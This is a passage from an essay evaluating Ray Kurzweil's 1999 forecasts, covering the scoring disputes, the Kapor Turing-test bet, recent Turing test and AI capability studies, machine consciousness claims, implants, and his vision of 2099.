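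The average of this distribution is just under 55 percent. The chance that *p* is as high as the 86 percent Kurzweil claimed is about one in a hundred. The calculation assumes that Armstrong's verdicts were right and that the paragraphs succeeded or failed independently.

Armstrong thought a single judge was unreliable, so he had nine volunteers rate statements from a list of 172 on a five-point scale, from true through "cannot decide" to false (*Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong 2013). Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. Weighting the volunteers equally, so that those who rated the most statements did not dominate, made very little difference. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works, was harsher, with 30 percent on the true side and 57 percent on the false side.

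Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined how to classify and judge predictions about AI, with Kurzweil's book and Searle's Chinese room paper among its five case studies.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 chapter, which he split into 105 statements. He told assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the pandemic, and to disregard how obvious a statement was. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement. The results, which Armstrong published as *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), were much worse than those for 2009:

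| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 50% |

The assessors who rated each statement agreed unanimously on only five, and they called all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes. Another was that these projections could fool people about whether someone was physically present. A third read, "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing." The last two were that this environment would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and that people would often prefer it even when a human partner was nearby.

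The statement that "the human underclass continues as an issue" had the best average score. It scored slightly better than a prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Armstrong gave Kurzweil credit for the privacy prediction, which he considered far from trivial in 1999. He also suspected that most people's predictions for 2019 would have been a lot worse.

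### Why the scores differ

The scores depend heavily on the grader's rules. Armstrong graded ten paragraphs himself, and a reader who graded the same ten gave Kurzweil between 10 and 20 percent. In one, Kurzweil predicted that people would talk to computers to make simple purchases and inquiries, and that the software would often have an animated face. Armstrong thought this described Apple's assistant Siri nearly perfectly, apart from the face, and called it weakly true. The reader called it false, because Siri had no face and talking to it was nothing like a video call with a person. The reader required every part of a paragraph to be basically right, and acknowledged that scoring sentence by sentence would have produced a higher figure.

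Dividing the text more finely can also make a score too high. Armstrong's 2013 list treated the intelligent highways and the conventional local roads as two statements. One volunteer explained in a comment on the results that he had marked the highways false and the local roads true. This gave Kurzweil half marks for a passage whose only surprising claim had failed. The statement about local roads would have been true even if he had never thought of intelligent roads.

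The meaning of "common" is similarly disputed. Kurzweil marked his prediction that three-dimensional chips "are commonly used" as correct because manufacturers used them in most image sensors. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, called them a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would have only about 6 percent of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. In these disputes, Kurzweil tends to call something common if people can buy it and some do, while most readers would expect to see it often.

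All the percentages count each statement as separate evidence, but the statements often depend on each other. The five unanimous failures for 2019 all depend on convincing virtual presence. When that technology did not arrive, the statements about its uses had to fail too, so one mistake was counted five times. Likewise, wireless internet access made several of the 2009 statements true together. A chapter that expressed the same ideas in fewer statements could have received a quite different score.

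The scores also do not account for how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong argued that even 30 percent was much better than chance, because a specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed, but nobody has worked out what score chance would produce. A fair comparison would need predictions that other informed people made in 1999, or their opinions of Kurzweil's predictions before the results were known. The volunteers knew whose predictions they were rating and judged them in hindsight, when it is hard to remember which ones had seemed bold.

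The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score, 7 percent, in *futurist predictions* (2022). He was responding to an article in which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the 86 percent figure, which covered only the 2009 chapter, as the record of all the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had linked to, which includes predictions from Kurzweil's other books. His score is therefore a good reply to Diamandis, but it is not directly comparable to Kurzweil's 86 percent.

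Luu's comparison with other forecasters also shows that accuracy means little without considering how difficult the predictions were. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the programmer Steve Yegge about 50 percent, the latter for nine predictions about the software industry. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims. Luu observes that a forecaster using Caplan's method can never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Kurzweil was trying to predict big changes decades ahead, so he was bound to score lower than Caplan.

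| Scorer | What they scored | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 statements about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 statements about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, 2012 | 10 random paragraphs about 2009 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| A reader of Armstrong's | The same 10 paragraphs | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
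| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | Statements about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 assessors, 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia list, several books | 7% | Not given |

Kurzweil's rows count "essentially correct" as true and leave out "partly correct". The volunteers' and assessors' rows leave out "cannot decide".

Despite these problems, two comparisons are fairly reliable. Every outside scorer gave Kurzweil a far lower score than he gave himself, including Armstrong, who allowed him two extra years. Armstrong's volunteers also rated the 2019 chapter lower than the 2009 chapter on the same scale, although different volunteers rated each chapter.

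### Whether the forecasts were only early

Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil predicts the right developments but dates them too early, because his 2009 chapter describes 2019 fairly well. Armstrong described two versions of this idea in a 2020 post. If everything arrives ten years late, the 2019 chapter should be mostly true in 2029. If change since 1999 has been half as fast as Kurzweil expected, the twenty years to 2019 become forty, and the chapter should come true in 2039. Both versions move the 2009 forecasts to 2019, so those forecasts can't be used to tell which version is right. One commenter gave the ten-year delay a 15 percent chance and the half-speed version 25 percent, and so thought that probably neither was right.

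Many of the predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any forecaster's score rises with time, and a rising score would not prove either version. A better test is whether the predictions that failed in 2019 are coming true at a similar pace, and as of 2026 they are not.

The forecasts about conversation with machines have done best. According to the forum post *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, Kurzweil predicted that for 2019 people would be "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. This looks a few years early, since in 2026 people do use chatbots as companions and tutors, and some describe the relationship as romantic. He also predicted, according to the same post, that most interaction with computers would be through gestures and speech. People now routinely give computers instructions in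 ordinary language, but they still type many of them.

His forecasts about hardware have not come true. He wrote of 2019, "Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are now a prevalent form of computing circuitry", but in 2026 commercial processors are still made of silicon. Virtual-reality headsets are on sale, but displays in glasses and contact lenses have not become the main way of communicating, and no product offers a convincing sense of touch over the whole body. By 2020, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had written that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better with software. The commenter's example was the wide use of neural nets, which most people in 1999 would have dismissed.

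Other forecasts were held up by people's preferences. Price-performance curves can help predict when machines will be able to do something, but not when people will want them to. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019. The technology was ready by then, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic kept them at home in 2020.

The life expectancy prediction is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a steady delay. The book predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019, and no country is close to that in 2026. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date for gains of more than a year per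 year from 2011 to 2029, so the prediction slipped eighteen years in fifteen years.

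## The forecasts for 2029 and 2099 as they stand in 2026

The book's next chapter of forecasts is for 2029, three years away. Kurzweil predicted that machines would by then routinely pass the Turing test, though people would still argue over whether machine intelligence equaled human intelligence in all its variety. Machines would claim to be conscious, and most people would accept the claim. Neural implants would connect people directly to computers and improve their senses, memory and reasoning. Life expectancy would be about 120. He also expected machines to be creating important knowledge with little human help, and almost nobody to be working in factories, farming or transport.

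Later retellings often date the first accepted pass of the Turing test to 2019, but the book predicted only disputed reports of a pass for that year. Kurzweil now describes the 2029 forecast more strongly than he wrote it. Discussing his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, on Science Friday, he said he had predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would be able to do basically anything a human can do, though in the 1999 book's chapter on 2029 that is still in dispute.

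### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will send the money to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor argues in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and emotions, and never write down most of what they learn. A machine that had read a whole library might win a quiz show, but a clever judge could expose it by asking about ordinary human life. Kurzweil replies with the book's plan, in which engineers copy the brain's methods and the machine then reads all of human literature. He adds that a simulated body would give it whatever physical experience it needed. He agrees that responding well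 to emotion is the hardest part of the Turing test, but he thinks engineers can copy this ability from the brain like any other.

So far, Kurzweil's forecast that machines would learn by reading has held up better than his forecast that they would be built by copying the brain. Developers trained large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, mostly on enormous amounts of text rather than copying the brain region by region. The models can write convincingly about toothache or grief because so many people have described both. Kapor thought that learning from text would not be enough, and he could still be right about a long interview with a judge who knows what to ask.

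The bet requires that kind of interview. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer will have to invent a life story, and the human candidates may invent theirs too.

At least two of the three judges must call the computer human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three human candidates.

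Even a computer that imitated humans perfectly would often fail to meet both conditions. If the judges ranked the candidates at random and each called the lowest one the machine, the computer would meet the first condition in 84 percent of trials but both conditions in only 56 percent. A session has at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitator has a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three and an 18 percent chance of passing all three. The committee that runs the test, with one member for each side and a neutral third, will need to set the required number of passes beforehand.

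Kurzweil can call for a Turing test session before 2029 if he raises the money. There is no public report of one, and the bet remains open as of December 2026. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and 525 of them together gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

Kurzweil has also said that he could lose the bet and still be right. In 2010 he wrote that his forecast would be vindicated if a machine passed the Turing test in 2033, as one does in his film *The Singularity Is Near*. He was extending his "essentially correct" label to a prediction that was not due for another nineteen years.

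### Recent Turing tests

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In June 2014 the organizers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that he did not claim the money. He had talked to the chatbot and found it poor. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. His forecast of unreliable reports of computers passing the test by 2019 had therefore come true five years early.

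There is now much better evidence on whether machines can pass the Turing test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, got 56 percent, which was not significantly different from an even split. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, got 23 percent, and GPT-4o, without a persona, got 21 percent.

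A perfect imitator would score 50 percent, so GPT-4.5's 73 percent suggests that participants could tell it from the human to some extent but usually misjudged which was which. Judges who had studied how these models write might use the same differences to identify the machine. This matters for the bet because its judges will have two hours with each candidate and good reason to prepare.

A Finnish experiment tested whether a less widely spoken language would make imitation harder. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges completed 36 games and gave their opinion about five times in each. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the model met the standard for a pass that they had set in advance. But with only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who are right about two-thirds of the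 time, so it does not establish that they could only guess.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They argue that it is premature to claim that a model has passed. One of the researchers, Diane Proudfoot, criticized the book's scholarship in *Science* in 1999. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times, so the result is better evidence of how much the test's design matters than of how the models of 2026 would perform.

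Machines can pass short Turing tests in 2026, three years before the book's forecast date of 2029. Nobody has reported running the test Kurzweil agreed to, so it is unknown whether machines can pass it.

### Human-level AI by 2029

A machine that passes for human in conversation may still be unable to do most human jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability to work more directly by giving them tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

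If that trend continued to the end of 2029, models would complete half of the tasks that take a person about 36,000 hours, or eighteen years of full-time work. If each doubling took twice as long, the figure would be about 1,000 hours, or half a year. Like Kurzweil's extrapolations, this one depends heavily on the doubling time, and it applies only to the abilities the tasks measure.

The models are weaker where success is hard to score. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions whose results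 may take years to appear, such as which line of research to pursue.

Progress in AI research could speed up progress in every other field. After three months inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and says AI itself is probably responsible for most of the increase. This is an unusually direct example of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, since the technology is helping to build its own successor. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

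Well-informed people draw very different dates from this evidence. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because AI has progressed rapidly in fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked.

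Two weeks later, Patel hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both an intelligence explosion of this kind and full automation are harder targets than Kurzweil's, which only requires a machine to match people generally by the end of 2029. Even Erdil's forecast therefore leaves considerable room for Kurzweil to be right.

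Some people think human-level AI has already arrived. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen argues this in the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, but acknowledges that many experts disagree. The book predicted a similar dispute for 2029.

Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, saying "I still predict 2029" in a January 2026 podcast interview with Peter Diamandis, which TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* describes. He expected people to remain unconvinced in 2026 but perhaps not in 2027 or 2028. He also set a higher standard for human-level AI than the book did, requiring expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them, which no person has.

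Kurzweil also still dates the singularity to 2045, and PC Gamer reports that he now describes it as people merging their brains with AI. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders use the word for a turning point they think has already come, with AI now changing things faster than people can keep up. The two claims could both be right because they refer to different events.

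Hardware has not kept pace with software. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1999 money. It peaks at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second at standard precision, and the book predicts 200,000 times as much for that price in 2029. At the much lower precision that AI programs can use, the gap shrinks to a factor of several thousand. Today's leading models run in large data centers, so their abilities have arrived well before the cheap computing that Kurzweil expected to come first.

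### Claims of consciousness

The forecast about consciousness covers what machines say about themselves and what people believe about them. Whether the machines are conscious is a separate question, and Searle denied that any program could be.

Companies largely determine what their models say about being conscious. A model trained on human writing can easily describe an inner life, because people constantly describe theirs, and companies then train it to answer in a particular way. In its Model Spec, the published rules for its models, OpenAI instructed them in 2025 to make no confident claim either way about their own consciousness and to describe the question as open if a user pressed them. Anthropic's constitution, a document it uses to train Claude, encourages the model to approach questions about its own existence with curiosity, according to a statement by the company's chief executive,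 Dario Amodei, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

Users can still get chatbots to say that they are conscious, but the leading companies do not train them to insist on it. This part of the forecast is therefore not yet true, although a company could make it true by changing how it trains its models. Such claims would be poor evidence of consciousness, since the same model could have been trained to deny being conscious.

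Most people do not yet accept that machines are conscious. In a 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, the median American adult gave a 5 percent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 30 percent chance that they would exist by 2034. The median AI researcher gave chances of 1 percent and 25 percent. If those answers are a guide, broad acceptance by 2029 would require a rapid change of opinion.

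Such a change is possible. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told Fortune he expects that many researchers, perhaps most, will relatively soon consider AI systems serious candidates for consciousness, though this is weaker than accepting that they are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says flatly that AI systems are not conscious and must not become so. He warns that the opposite view would upset existing political and ethical arrangements. Kurzweil, in his argument for the bet, again expects politics to decide the question: people will treat human-level machines as conscious because the machines "will get mad at us if we don't". Suleyman's warning is a sign that politics may instead work against treating machines as conscious, particularly while companies decide how the machines respond.

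### Implants and life expectancy

Very few people have brain implants. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counts about 26 users of Neuralink's device and 15 of Synchron's. Neuralink's users all have severe disabilities and use the implant to control a phone or tablet. No brain implant of this kind is on the American market, and the head of another implant company expects the first approval in perhaps three or four years. The implants the book predicts for improving healthy people's memory and reasoning are therefore very unlikely to be available by 2029.

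In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company developing an alternative in which people would inhale particles that let a magnetic cap read and stimulate their neurons. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company is still experimenting on mice and that its cap was a mock-up.

The life expectancy forecast is further from being met. The world average is about 73 years, and even the longest-lived countries, which are in the mid-eighties, would have to gain more than thirty years of life expectancy to reach 120 by 2029. Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that Kurzweil now expects medicine to begin adding at least one year of healthy life per year around 2032. In 2016 he had given 2029 for a similar milestone. Gefen notes that most work on aging itself is still in cell studies, animal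 experiments or early human trials.

### The world of 2099

In the book's last forecast chapter, set in 2099, humans and computers are no longer clearly distinct. Most conscious beings have no permanent body. They exist as software, move between machines, and take physical form when they want to. A minority still think with biological neurons, and nearly all of them have implants, without which they could not follow the others' conversations. Minds merge and divide so freely that nobody can say how many people there are, and life expectancy is no longer a meaningful term.

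An observer in 2099 could check some of this by surveying how many people had implants and testing whether people without them understood those who had them. Courts would have decided whether a program could own property or vote. The observer could also test whether an uploaded person had the memories and habits of the original, but McGinn's worry would remain, because the copy could pass every such test without being conscious.

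Other claims depend on what makes someone the same person over time. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern, so he would say that a woman whose backup starts running after an accident has survived it. Someone who thinks a person is a living human body would say that she died and that a program now has her memories. The two could agree on every observable fact and still disagree about whether anyone in 2099 lives indefinitely. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, argues that after enough gradual enhancements, the person who remains may not be the one who began, and that people could end their lives this way without knowing it.

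Dividing minds are a problem for Kurzweil's own view. If a computer runs two copies of one person, each continues the pattern equally well and so has an equal claim to be the original. But one person cannot be identical to two different people. Kurzweil could say that the original has ceased to exist, even though both copies work perfectly. Or he could follow the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and that identity matters less than people suppose. Anyone who identifies people with living human bodies avoids the problem and can still take a census in 2099 by counting bodies. The prediction that people will be impossible to count therefore assumes something like Kurzweil's theory.

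Whether the predicted merger of humans and machines comes true also depends on how "merger" is defined. Kurzweil told Fortune in 2026 that putting language into a machine is already "a way of us expanding who we are". By that standard the merger has begun, and it would be hard to say when it was complete. A stricter standard, such as most people having a working connection between their brain and a computer, would make the forecast clearly testable.

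Molly's last conversation with Kurzweil ends with the question of identity. She can now take whatever form he likes. He says it is a pity that he must wait a century to meet her, and she adds that he must also wait a century to be her. She may mean this literally, if a person is a pattern and patterns can merge.
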